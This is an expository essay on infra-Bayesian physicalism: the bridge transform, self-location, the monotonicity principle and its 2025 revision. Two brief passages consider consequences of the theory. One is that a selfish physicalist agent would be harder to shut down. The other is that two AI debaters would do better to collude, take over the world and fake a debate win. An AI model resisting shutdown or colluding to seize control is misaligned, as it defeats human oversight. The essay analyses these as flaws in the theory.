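A physical theory describes every particle in the world without identifying which ones make up the agent. An agent that believes such a theory still has to work out where it is in that world and what it controls. Researchers at MIRI call this problem naturalized induction. Kosoy and Appel's answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent finds itself by working out which parts of the world depend on the output of its own program. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) contains the proofs.

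### The cost of a bridge rule

AIXI's hypotheses are about its own data, for example that sending a certain signal to its arm will lead to a certain picture from its camera. The laws of physics are about fields and particles instead, so to use them, AIXI has to add a bridge rule that specifies what matter makes up the camera and the arm and how their physical states translate into its data.

In *14*, the fourteenth episode of an AI safety podcast, Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy about why she distrusts bridge rules. She starts from Occam's razor. Physicists like quantum field theory partly because it is simple, but a bridge rule that translates quantum fields into the pixels of one camera is very complicated. She and Appel think it probably takes longer to write down than the laws of physics do. An agent that prefers short hypotheses would then have no short, true hypothesis to choose.

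Kosoy and Appel argue that this extra learning can matter even if the agent does it only once, because learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict. A predictor like Solomonoff's makes a limited number of mistakes before it has learned a thousand-bit rule, and those mistakes matter little over a long life. But suppose an agent gets a reward only when it enters the right password, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Each extra bit in the password doubles the search, so a 30-bit password takes about half a billion guesses on average.

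The bridge rule also distorts what the agent finds plausible. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. AIXI has to consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, after which one of the constants of nature doubles. A physicist would find this absurd, because the laws of nature would have to depend on one particular camera. But AIXI's hypotheses are about pixels, so "all the pixels are black" has a very short description, and AIXI finds the hypothesis only slightly less likely than ordinary physics.

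An agent like AIXI also can't reason about its origins. People treat the fact that the theory of evolution explains why they exist as evidence for it, and they use the theory to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. AIXI's hypotheses begin with its first observation, so AIXI has nothing about its existence to explain.

Kosoy and Appel's last complaint is that the agent could be manipulated. A superintelligence in some hypothetical universe could simulate the agent's surroundings and design the simulation to need a much simpler bridge rule than the real world does. The agent would become nearly certain that it was inside the simulation, and the superintelligence could then induce it to do something irreversible. Kosoy told Filan that Orseau and Ring's earlier attempt to embed AIXI in space and time had problems of its own, and that they did little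 to follow it up.

### A joint belief about programs and physics

A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule. It describes two things together, the physical world and the outputs of programs.

The physical part is a set Φ of possible states of the universe. A state can be a whole history, and each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe atoms and another fields. The computational part is a set Γ of computational universes, each of which assigns an output, correct or not, to every program on some finite list. If there are ten programs and each outputs 0 or 1, Γ has 1,024 members, and only one of them gets every output right. Programs that never halt are also assigned outputs, which is harmless because no observation will ever contradict them.

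The hypothesis, Θ, is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state. It is a convex set of generalised distributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. If Θ contains a distribution, it also contains every distribution with lower probabilities, including the one that gives 0 to everything.

Importantly, Θ can tie the two parts together. Before a computer finishes a calculation, the agent doesn't know what the program will output or what number will appear on the screen, but it is sure that the two will match. Filan asked whether someone has to specify by hand which physical situations are tied to which programs. Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a prior over hypotheses with many different ties, or none, and that evidence narrows them down. This avoids hand-written bridge rules, but it makes the agent's ability to find itself depend on learning,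 the least developed part of the theory.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform is based on the idea that the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. To make this exact, Kosoy and Appel add a third variable, α, which is the set of all computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish from the true one.

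*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates α with the multiplication 7 × 9. If every universe in α gives the answer 63, the computation is running somewhere. If one universe in α gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer. In that case, nobody has ever entered the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. A program with more than two possible outputs can also be partly running, if α excludes some but not all of the wrong outputs.

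The transform takes the hypothesis Θ and produces Br(Θ), a set of generalised distributions over triples (y, α, x). A distribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. Every triple with a positive probability has y ∈ α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. In each triple, replace y with s(y). Discard the triple if s(y) is not in α, and otherwise drop α and keep the pair (s(y), x). The resulting distribution over pairs must belong to Θ.

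The first condition means that the physical world never rules out the true computational universe. The second is a tampering test. If nothing in the physical world distinguishes y from some other universe, then replacing y with that universe must produce a combination of outputs and physical state that the agent already thought possible. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* restates the test as an inequality. For any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the outputs and the physical state, no tampering may raise its expected value above the highest that Θ allows.

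Kosoy and Appel concede that this reading isn't what led them to the definition. They justify it mostly by its mathematical properties.

### One program and one lamp

In the smallest example, a single program outputs 0 or 1, and the world is a lamp that is dark or lit. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

In the wired hypothesis, the lamp is lit if the output is 1 and dark if it is 0. The possible pairs are (0, dark) and (1, lit), and Θ contains every generalised distribution over them. In the unwired hypothesis, the lamp is lit whatever the program outputs, so the possible pairs are (0, lit) and (1, lit).

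If the program is running, α is {0} or {1}, because the world reveals the output. If it isn't running, α is {0, 1}.

Suppose the wired hypothesis is true and the program isn't running, so that the triple is (0, {0, 1}, dark). If s changes every output to 1, the triple becomes (1, {0, 1}, dark). The test keeps the pair (1, dark) because 1 is in {0, 1}, but the wired hypothesis rules that pair out, so the triple fails. The triple (1, {0, 1}, lit) fails in the same way when s changes every output to 0. Now suppose the program is running and the triple is (0, {0}, dark). Changing the output to 1 gives (1, {0}, dark), which the test discards because 1 is not in {0}. That leaves the distribution that gives 0 to everything, which every hypothesis contains, so the triple passes.

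Under the unwired hypothesis, (0, {0, 1}, lit) becomes (1, lit) when s changes the output. This pair is possible, so the triple passes. The triple (0, {0}, lit) also passes, for the same reason as before.

| | Wired: the lamp shows the output | Unwired: the lamp is always lit |
|---|---|---|
| Program running (α is {0} or {1}) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Program not running (α is {0, 1}) | Ruled out | Allowed |

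So the transform establishes that the program is running in the wired world but leaves the question open in the unwired one. In general, it can never show that a program isn't running. Kosoy and Appel defend this limitation by arguing that any description of the world may leave out detail. The unwired lamp, for example, might contain a chip that runs the program.

The lamp can also depend only partly on the program's output. Suppose it is lit with probability 90% if the output is 1 and 30% if it is 0. This is equivalent to a lamp that shows the output 60% of the time and ignores the program the other 40%, in which case it is lit three times out of four. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, the highest probability the transform allows for "not running" is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 40% here, 0 for the wired lamp and 100% for the unwired one.

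### Why a single probability distribution won't do

A reader of Kosoy and Appel's work asked whether ordinary probability theory would be enough. Kosoy said no, because with Bayesian hypotheses the transform makes more or less every program count as running all the time. The lamp example shows why Bayesian hypotheses have this effect.

Suppose the lamp is unwired and always lit, but the agent is certain that the program outputs 0. Its hypothesis is then a single distribution that gives (0, lit) probability 1. The triple (0, {0, 1}, lit) passed before, but it now fails because it becomes (1, lit) when s changes the output, and the hypothesis no longer allows that pair. The program therefore counts as running, although it has no connection to the lamp.

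An agent that gives each output 50% probability has nearly the same problem. When s changes every output to 1, a distribution in which the program isn't running puts all its probability on (1, lit), but the hypothesis allows that pair at most 50%. A distribution can still give "not running" some probability m, but then its probabilities add up to at most 1 − m. If they add up to 1, the program is certain to be running. This may be why Kosoy says "more or less".

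The bridge transform looks for physical states that carry information about a program's output. A Bayesian hypothesis already contains information about that output, whatever happens physically. In Kosoy's example, an agent that knows the answer to 2 + 2 will conclude that the universe is always running that computation. Knightian uncertainty leaves the output entirely open, so only the physical world can provide information about it.

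This seems to make it subjective whether a program is running, since any fact the agent's hypothesis asserts counts as fixed by the physical world. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is itself part of the physical world. Once it has learned a program's output, its memory depends on that output, and a second agent that knew this would agree that the world has fixed the output. They haven't turned this reply into a theorem about agreement between agents.

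### How the agent finds itself

The agent is a program G that takes a history h of past actions and observations and outputs the next action. A program can obtain its own source code through quining, a standard trick, so the agent can treat "the output of G on history h" as one of the programs in Γ. If a hypothesis implies that the universe is running G on h, then the agent exists in that universe and has experienced h under that hypothesis, and the agent doesn't have to identify its camera or its arm to work this out.

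Kosoy gave Filan the example of a red room. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with the red room as input. The program outputs either "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand", and the agent compares the physical world under each output. If the worlds differ, then according to the hypothesis, the agent is looking at a red room somewhere in the universe.

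Covering the camera with a towel no longer causes trouble. A hypothesis in which physics changes when the camera goes black would have to single out either the camera among all physical objects or the computation in which the agent sees black, and specifying that computation takes roughly as many bits as the agent's source code. Kosoy and Appel also argue that simulators lose their advantage, because the true hypothesis no longer carries the penalty of a complicated bridge rule. The simulation hypothesis remains possible, but it isn't overwhelmingly more likely than the truth.

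Theories of the agent's origins also become meaningful. If a hypothesis implies that G never runs, the agent's choices make no difference, so the agent can ignore that hypothesis. Hypotheses under which the agent probably exists have more influence on what it does. A hypothesis in which copies of the agent see every possible history usually has little influence, because everything happens whatever the agent does.

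The number of copies of an agent with the same history doesn't matter in this theory. Filan asked whether an agent should think it more likely that it lives in a universe with ten copies of itself than in one with a single copy, as some philosophers believe. Kosoy answered that a program is either running or not, and that there is no such thing as the number of times it is running. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear how many copies to count when two servers sit side by side, when one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or when a computer has thicker wires. The theory does distinguish a copy that sees a red room from one that sees a green room, because their histories are different programs.

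This also determines how a physicalist agent would recognise itself inside a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on the output of G, so the transform counts G as running inside the predictor, whatever the predictor is made of. The hypothesis has to include this dependence, but it doesn't have to state that the predictor contains a copy of the agent.

### From running programs to a choice of policy

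An agent's loss function shouldn't be defined on Φ, because each hypothesis has its own set of physical states. An agent that wants paperclips might adopt a theory of quantum fields in which paperclips don't appear. It could translate from fields to paperclips, but the translation would be another bridge rule, with the same drawbacks.

Kosoy and Appel instead define the loss as a function L(y, α) of the outputs of programs and of which outputs the physical world has fixed. All hypotheses share these two variables, whatever their physics. For an agent that cares only about its own experience, the relevant programs are G run on each history. Suppose a red room has a loss of 2 and a green room a loss of 6. If the universe runs G only with the green room as input, the loss is 6. If it also runs G with the red room as input, the loss in Kosoy and Appel's version is 2, the loss of the best-off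 copy. This choice reflects a restriction on values discussed in the next section.

An agent can also care about things it never observes. If it wants more gliders in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of black and white cells, the relevant programs are those that compute how the cells change. A pattern of cells counts as real if the universe runs the computations that produce it. A diamond maximiser would work the same way, with a theory of physics replacing the rules of the Game of Life. Kosoy and Appel don't know how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance.

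The agent evaluates a policy π in three steps.

First, the agent applies the bridge transform to each of its hypotheses, drops the physical state x, and averages the results using its prior probabilities for the hypotheses. It averages last because averaging first can hide the fact that a program is running. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, one in which the lamp is lit only when the program's output is 1 and one in which it is lit only when the output is 0. The program is certainly running under either hypothesis. But if the agent averaged them first, the lamp would have a 50% chance of being lit whatever the output, and the program might appear not to be running.

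Second, it keeps only the pairs (y, α) in which G behaves as π prescribes.

Third, it computes the worst-case expected loss,

L(π) = max E_θ[L(y, α)],

where θ ranges over the distributions that remain. The best policy is the one with the lowest L(π).

The second step supplies the counterfactuals that agents built on logical induction lacked. In the five-and-ten problem, let the loss be the amount by which the agent falls short of $10. A hypothesis with Knightian uncertainty about G allows both "G takes the 5" and "G takes the 10". Keeping only the first gives a loss of 5 and keeping only the second gives a loss of 0, so the agent takes the 10. If a Bayesian hypothesis instead assigned probability 1 to "G takes the 5", keeping only "G takes the 10" would leave an empty set. An empty set has an expected loss of 0, the best possible, so the agent would take whatever action it was certain it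 wouldn't take. Kosoy notes that this happens with most policies when the hypotheses are Bayesian. The effect resembles the chicken rule, but here it is unwanted.

The second step needs refining, because an agent that had to follow π on every history would be responsible for copies of itself created with false memories, and it could never trust its own memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore require G to follow π only on histories whose earlier steps the universe has run and in which the agent's computer has reported correct results. They call the definition tentative because the only result they had proved in its favour is that the outcome never depends on what π prescribes for histories that π itself would prevent.

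The same machinery yields a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as the agent. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10 in base 2. Kosoy and Appel found no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI, an agent with a perfect score. They expect agents with arbitrarily high scores to exist once the theory covers unlimited time, but haven't proved it. The theory therefore currently offers exact comparisons between agents but no perfectly intelligent agent, which is close to the possibility Ngo raised in 2020.

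### What is proved and what is missing

Kosoy and Appel prove that every hypothesis has a bridge transform, and that dropping α from the transform gives back the original hypothesis. The transform therefore adds a judgement about which programs are running without changing any belief about physics. Replacing a hypothesis with a more specific one, or describing the same world in finer detail, never makes a running program stop counting as running. If the agent takes α as the physical state and applies the transform again, it learns nothing new. Kosoy also proves that when the outputs of some programs could count either as mathematics or as part of the physical state, the agent learns at least as much about which other programs are running if it treats those outputs as mathematics.

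The most reassuring theorem covers the case where the world really is divided into an agent and an environment, and the environment responds only to what the agent has actually done. In that case, a self-interested physicalist agent assigns every policy the same loss as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent does. This remains true if the agent has a computer, provided that the programs it can run have nothing to do with its own decisions.

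The physicalist extension doesn't yet agree with the theory of the previous section on Newcomb-like problems, which the earlier theory handled best. If a predictor simulates a self-interested agent in a situation that never arises, the agent counts the simulation as one of its experiences and may care about the simulated loss. Kosoy and Appel call this an artifact that an agent with other values should be able to avoid, but they left the proof for later.

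All of these theorems assume finitely many programs, physical states and time steps. Kosoy has since proposed a mathematical structure for infinite collections of programs.

The theory puts no limit on the agent's computing power either. With only ten programs that output 0 or 1, there are 1,024 computational universes and more than 10³⁰⁸ possible sets α, and the definition quantifies over every function from Γ to itself. Computing the transform doesn't require listing all of these, but Kosoy and Appel leave its computational complexity as an open question. They also imagine the agent finding its policy by brute-force search. So the theory describes a reasoner that is part of its world and may be ignorant of some mathematical facts, but doesn't yet describe one with limited computing power. Kosoy told Filan that physicalism adds nothing to the treatment of logical uncertainty as such. In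 her view, infra-Bayesianism already handles it when the agent has a computer to experiment with, and physicalism is needed for questions about bridge rules, the agent's existence and its prior.

The more serious gap is that Kosoy and Appel published the theory without regret bounds for physicalist agents. There was therefore no proof that such an agent would ever learn how programs relate to physics, which it needs to know to locate itself within a physical theory.

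### A quantum test case

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* contains the fullest application of the framework. Its toy agent measures a quantum system, acts on it, and writes each observation and action on a memory tape. In the Copenhagen interpretation, each measurement collapses the system to a single outcome, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The toy model has no collapse. Its hypothesis leaves the agent's policy entirely open and applies the Born rule to every possible measurement of the agent and its surroundings, without assuming how the results of different measurements are correlated.

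The bridge transform then determines which versions of the agent are running. It can count two versions that saw different outcomes as both running, so the result is a kind of many-worlds interpretation. Its probabilities don't exactly match those of the Copenhagen interpretation, and a single qubit is enough for a counterexample. The probabilities would agree if the contents of the memory tape were the only physical fact, but some joint measurements of the agent and its surroundings carry more information about the agent's program than the tape does.

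The two interpretations agree approximately. If the Born rule makes an outcome almost certain, some version of the agent almost certainly experiences it, and if the rule makes an outcome very unlikely, there may well be no version that does. If the agent can get from any state to any other, a policy that is nearly optimal in the long run under one interpretation is also nearly optimal under the other. But if the first measurement fixes the agent's loss forever, the two can assign different losses, because the physicalist agent gives more weight to the branches in which it does well.

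The interpretations also recommend different actions in the Wigner's friend thought experiment, where Wigner measures a whole laboratory with his friend inside it. The friend wants to influence Wigner's result, and she chooses one policy if she believes that her own observation collapsed the system. If she is a physicalist agent, she chooses a different policy, the one that is best if no collapse took place.

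Kosoy and Appel didn't design the transform for quantum mechanics, so its approximate agreement with the Born rule counts somewhat in the theory's favour, although the hypothesis includes the rule from the start. The application doesn't test the theory's central claim, because the agent doesn't have to find itself in a description that leaves it out. The toy model divides the universe into agent and environment in advance, its only programs are the agent's own decisions, and the evolution of the world depends explicitly on those decisions. A realistic version would need to derive that dependence from an account of how the agent arose in that universe. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also calls the framework tentative and questions whether testing every function from Γ to itself is fully principled.

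### Work since 2021

About a year after publication, Kosoy wrote that she had spent most of her time on regret bounds for bandits and had made little progress on the open problems of physicalism. She had found no new faults in the framework. She still considered the restriction on values the strongest objection, but physicalism remained her best guess about naturalized induction and about the kind of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge to. She has since renamed the theory "Formal Computational Realism", partly because "physicalism" is a misleading label for a view that treats a physical theory as meaningless until it is combined with beliefs about computations.

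In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaced the bridge transform with a "conservative" version, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. Roughly, the original allows a program to be running or not, while the conservative version assumes that it isn't running unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must be. Both versions give the same result for the wired lamp, but under the conservative version the program definitely isn't running in the unwired case.

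The change removes the restriction on values, but learning more can now replace a confident conclusion with the opposite one, whereas under the original transform it could only rule possibilities out. Suppose a program can output 1 or 2 and the world has only one possible state, so nothing physical can vary. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy's later view is that some of the original asymmetry survives, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

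No one has proved that either transform is the only reasonable one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes looking for a list of conditions that exactly one transform satisfies, which would be direct evidence for uniqueness. The paper describes the missing connection to learning theory as the largest remaining gap, and its first proposed task is to define regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes low regret achievable.

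Kosoy has sketched such a definition. She argues that an agent can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because some experiments are irreversible, but that it can learn about mathematics by running computations, as long as it can ignore their side effects. Her agent therefore learns in a training phase, when a learning module runs computational experiments on a simulator and then writes a program. In the deployment phase, that program interacts with the outside world. The agent's prior over physical hypotheses is fixed, and the regret bound applies only to what it learns about computations. Kosoy hasn't yet shown that any algorithm satisfies the definition.

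## The monotonicity principle and the values it rules out

Many people would object to running a program that amounts to a person in agony, even if nobody saw the output. An agent built on the 2021 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism can't act on this objection because of what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Roughly, this principle means that an agent can never count running more computations as a loss.

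### Where the principle comes from

A physicalist agent's loss L(y, α) depends on the outputs of programs, y, and on α, the set of computational universes that the physical world doesn't distinguish from the true one. A smaller α means that the world reveals more outputs, so more programs are running. The principle is that for any y and any two sets α and α′ that contain it,

if α ⊆ α′, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′).

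With the outputs held fixed, running more programs can lower the loss or leave it alone, but can't raise it.

A designer can still write down a loss function that breaks this rule, but the theory gives it no effect. One reason is the bridge transform, which works out which programs the world is running. Suppose the transform allows a triple (y, α, x), and we replace α with a smaller set that still contains y. The tampering test changes y to another universe and discards the result if that universe isn't in the set, so with a smaller set it discards at least as much as before. The probabilities that remain are the same or lower. A hypothesis that contains a distribution also contains every distribution with lower probabilities, so the new triple passes too. Whenever the transform allows that a program isn't running, it therefore also allows that the program is running.

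The other reason is the worst-case rule. If the agent dislikes a program, the worst case is that the program is running, and the transform never excludes this. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel prove that the worst-case expected loss over any such set of distributions stays the same if L gives way to

L_max(y, α) = max L(y, β), over all β ⊆ α that contain y.

L_max always obeys the principle, so they conclude that one might as well require the loss function to obey it from the start.

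### Torture and ice cream

Let P be a program that simulates a person under torture in detail and then outputs 0 or 1. The agent can switch on a computer that runs P and prints the output. The agent's designer wants it to leave the computer off, and so sets the loss at 10 if P runs and 0 if it doesn't.

If the agent switches the computer on, the printout depends on P, so P is running and the loss is 10. If the agent leaves it off, nothing in its description of the world depends on P. But the transform doesn't rule out that P is running, so the worst-case loss is still 10, and the agent is indifferent.

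*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), a critique of the theory, describes a case in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years. Suppose the computer also runs a program Q, in which a child enjoys an ice cream, and that this lowers the loss by 1. Switching the computer on then gives a loss of 9. Leaving it off still gives a loss of 10, because in the worst case P is running somewhere and Q isn't. So the agent switches it on. Raising the penalty for P to ten million doesn't change this, since the losses become 9,999,999 and 10,000,000.

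The same thing happens to an agent that cares only about its own experiences. Kosoy's example is an agent that can find itself only in a red room or a green room. The principle requires that experiencing neither is the worst outcome and experiencing both is the best. If the green room is a torture chamber, the agent must rank being there at least as high as not existing. Kosoy and Appel's construction assigns a life that ends early the loss of its worst possible continuation, so an agent that dies after two pleasant days out of three counts the third day as the most horrible day possible. They note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

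The principle also rules out pure conflict. If one player's loss is always the other's gain, their loss functions are L and −L, and both can obey the principle only if L doesn't depend on which programs are running. Kosoy points out that this undermines debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other for a judge's verdict. Two physicalist debaters would do better to take over the world together and then run each debater's program with the input "I won the debate".

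### What the proposed solutions cost

In her later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection, and she wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

In 2021, she and Appel thought the most plausible solution was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. There was no evolutionary reason for humans to be, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of the human mind as metaphysically special. Human values would then need a separate theory, for agents who think in terms of a self and an outside world but live in a physicalist universe. Such a theory might have to add something to physics, such as a rule about which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This solution keeps physicalism as a theory of ideal reasoners, but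 it brings back the privileged observer that physicalism was supposed to remove. It also leaves open how an ideal reasoner could share a human's values.

Another solution reinterprets the preferences as beliefs. An agent has never died, so it can't be certain what follows. Suppose torture has a loss of 8, the end of all experience has a loss of 10, and a pleasant afterlife has a loss of 0. An agent that gives the afterlife a probability above 20% prefers death to torture without violating the principle. But people who are sure there is no afterlife can have the same preference, and the proposal implies that they are wrong about their own beliefs.

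One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work suggested that evolution gave people such a strong aversion to certain kinds of suffering that, as a side effect, some would rather not exist. That may be true, but an evolutionary explanation doesn't discredit a preference, since evolution presumably also explains why people want to live.

The last solution is to accept the principle. Kosoy has sometimes defended this by arguing that suffering uses resources that could go to something better, since a computer that simulates misery could simulate happiness instead. Kosoy and Appel similarly expected that an AI that learns a user's values and applies the monotonic version of them would do something close to what the user wants in all probable scenarios. The AI might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something worse, but they thought that if only those options were left, something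 must have gone terribly wrong earlier. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad. They saw little incentive for this, except that an AI looking for a compromise between users might build a world for each of them, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob.

These arguments assume an agent that is free to choose what to compute, so they don't cover decisions where it has to take the good and the bad together, as with the ice cream. Many real decisions are like this. Kosoy and Appel also warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

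### Is physicalism to blame?

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the fault lies in infra-Bayesianism, and that physicalism merely exposes it. The argument's only ethical assumption is that the badness of torturing exact copies of a person grows more slowly than the number of copies. Physicalism makes the stronger assumption that extra copies make no difference.

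An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case its hypotheses allow. If they don't constrain what happens inside quarks, then in the worst case quarks are full of copies of every kind of suffering. Suppose the agent is offered a deal in which it tortures a person and a child gets an ice cream. If a trillion copies of that person are already being tortured, and badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, one more adds only about half a millionth as much badness as the first did. Ice cream is good, so in the worst case there are no hidden copies of the child enjoying one, and this ice cream counts in full. The agent therefore accepts the deal even if one torture is 10,000 times as bad as an ice cream is good.

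A Bayesian in the same position has no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams, so it can refuse. An infra-Bayesian agent could also refuse if badness grew in proportion to the number of copies, because each new victim would then count in full. But the 2021 theory has no way to count copies, so it would need rebuilding to allow this.

Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes this assumption because it gives hypotheses good mathematical behaviour when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that this behaviour is important for learning, but doesn't know whether it is necessary. Her reply is correct, since a hypothesis that limited the probability of hidden torture would block the argument. But it is hard to see where that limit would come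 from. An agent can learn that the chairs in a room stay intact by looking at them, but it can't check for torture that it has no means of observing.

Another commenter proposed changing the worst-case rule. Random interference usually makes things worse, because most places people care about are already in good order. But a meteorite that hits a minefield may improve it. The commenter would therefore set the value of a thoroughly scrambled environment to zero and have Murphy push outcomes towards zero instead of towards the worst. Murphy would then help an agent fighting someone who wanted to maximise suffering. The commenter didn't know how this would affect the theory's proofs, and someone would have to determine what counts as a scrambled environment in each case.

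### Dropping the principle

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the extreme cases of the bridge transform, those in which as few programs as possible are running, but set the idea aside. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops it properly.

It first redefines a hypothesis as a set Θ of generalised distributions over pairs (y, α), with no physical states. Θ must meet two conditions much like those in the bridge transform. Every pair with positive probability must have y ∈ α, and tampering with a distribution in Θ must always give another distribution in Θ.

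The second condition prevents the agent from being sure of a program's output unless the program is running. Kosoy interprets it roughly as requiring that a program run if its output determines whether another program runs, and that logically equivalent programs either both run or both don't. Neither requirement implies that if a program might not be running, it also might be, so the earlier argument for the monotonicity principle no longer works.

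The conservative bridge transform gets such a hypothesis from a physical theory by starting with the original transform and keeping only the distributions whose sets α can't be made larger. It then adds back whatever tampering produces, together with mixtures and distributions with lower probabilities. Every hypothesis that meets the two conditions can arise in this way.

In the computer example, leaving the computer off now means that P isn't running, for a loss of 0. Switching it on gives a loss of 9, so the agent leaves it off. A selfish agent with several copies is also no longer restricted to caring about its best-off copy. An agent can now have a reason not to simulate a suffering person in detail merely to predict what they would do. It can instead use rough methods that rule out some of the simulation's possible outputs without running it in full. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*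 acknowledges that avoiding such simulations may interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might have to tolerate them on a single trusted computer.

The main drawback, as already described, is that learning more can reverse a confident conclusion about whether a program is running. Several proofs in the quantum application also rely on monotonicity and would need replacing. One of Kosoy and Appel's planned repairs for Newcomb's problem, in which the agent ignores its simulated copies because they aren't the best-off ones, would need replacing too.

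The new version doesn't fully answer the argument about quarks either. Suppose the agent's physical theory includes a sealed box and leaves open whether the box is empty or contains a printout of P's output. If there is a printout, P must be running, and even the conservative transform counts it. That is the worst case, so the loss is again 10 if the computer stays off and 9 if the agent switches it on, and the agent tortures someone to get an ice cream. If the theory instead gives the printout a probability of at most 10%, the loss from leaving the computer off is at most 1, and the agent refuses. Under the original transform, that limit would have made no difference. The 2025 version therefore lets an agent have ordinary values, but whether it acts on them depends on its beliefs about places it can't see.

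### A flaw in the theory or a discovery about values?

Exact theories have corrected intuitions before, as when a Dutch book shows that odds that had seemed reasonable guarantee a loss. A defender of the monotonicity principle could likewise argue that wanting a computation not to run may seem coherent only because nobody has examined it closely.

The comparison fails because the Dutch book argument identifies a penalty for incoherent beliefs, and nobody has identified a penalty for violating the monotonicity principle. A Bayesian with an ordinary utility function can want P not to run without contradicting itself or losing money, and since 2025 the theory has allowed a physicalist agent to want this too. The principle therefore follows from one definition of which programs are running and doesn't restrict coherent values in general.

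Logical induction gives up Gaifman inductivity, which is reasonable because there is a proof that no program can have it together with the other properties. Someone could still prove that an agent can't learn unless more detailed descriptions only ever narrow its uncertainty about which programs are running, and we would then similarly have to give up ordinary human preferences about suffering. Kosoy's conjecture points in this direction, but there is no such proof. Until there is one, the torture example counts against the 2021 theory. The 2025 version avoids that objection, but its compatibility with human preferences isn't independent evidence for it, because Kosoy changed the definition to achieve that compatibility.

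## Whether the results show that rationality has a precise ideal

The 2025 revision of infra-Bayesian physicalism changed one definition, and the theory now permits ordinary human preferences that it had ruled out. Anyone who thinks these theories describe what good reasoning is has to say how much of them was discovered and how much their inventors chose. The answer varies among the problems an embedded reasoner faces: forming beliefs about claims it can't yet prove, judging actions it may never take, learning about a world that none of its hypotheses fully describes, dealing with others who predict it, locating itself within a physical theory, and deciding what to value in that theory's terms.

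| Problem | What is exact | What is left open | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved claims | The logical induction criterion, which a program provably meets | How good the prices are on any given day | Definability, fruitfulness |
| Actions not taken | A criterion for picking an option each round, which a program provably meets | Effects on later rounds; what an untaken action would have led to | Definability, some fruitfulness |
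| A world beyond the agent's hypotheses | Worst-case values and bounds on regret | Which set of probabilities to use; fast algorithms | Definability, some fruitfulness |
| Predictors | The best policy in repeated, pseudocausal problems | Single rounds of some problems; who describes the predictor | Some fruitfulness |
| Finding oneself in physics | The bridge transform | Whether an agent can learn enough to use it; which version is right; computing limits | Part of definability |
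| Values | The monotonicity principle, which follows from the 2021 definitions | Which values are reasonable, since the 2025 version drops the principle | None |

The last column leaves out usefulness because showing it takes evidence about real systems, and uniqueness because the cases give it only mild support.

### How exact the theories are

Definability holds for beliefs about unproved claims and for choices that affect only the current round. But no theory handles all six problems. A logical inductor competes with rivals that have limited computing time, but the theory doesn't describe it as part of the physical world. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does describe its agent that way, but it puts no limit on the agent's computing time. No one has proved that a single agent could meet all the separate standards.

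How much this matters depends on how exact a theory the realist expects. Kosoy objected to both halves of Ngo's original contrast between momentum and evolutionary fitness. Fitness is roughly an organism's expected number of descendants, which is precise enough for biologists to study evolution with equations. Momentum is not well defined in general relativity unless spacetime flattens out at great distances, and ours doesn't. Physicists, biologists and economists build successful models with atoms, fitness and demand, although none of these concepts has a sharp boundary.

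Demski agreed with Ngo that rationality is more like fitness than like momentum, but he didn't see this as a reason to stop looking for a theory. Population genetics is thoroughly mathematical, but its models are unrealistic, typically assuming that generations never overlap and that any animal is equally likely to mate with any other. Demski expected theories of agency to be similarly mathematical and unrealistic. He thought Ngo would have identified their real disagreement better by contrasting momentum with the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present.

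Filan believed that there is a neat mathematical theory of ideal rationality, and that a theory of bounded rationality would turn out about as neat as electromagnetism. When Demski asked what the alternative would look like, Filan described a world in which the best theories of rationality were only as precise as theories of liberalism, or as explanations of why England industrialised before other countries.

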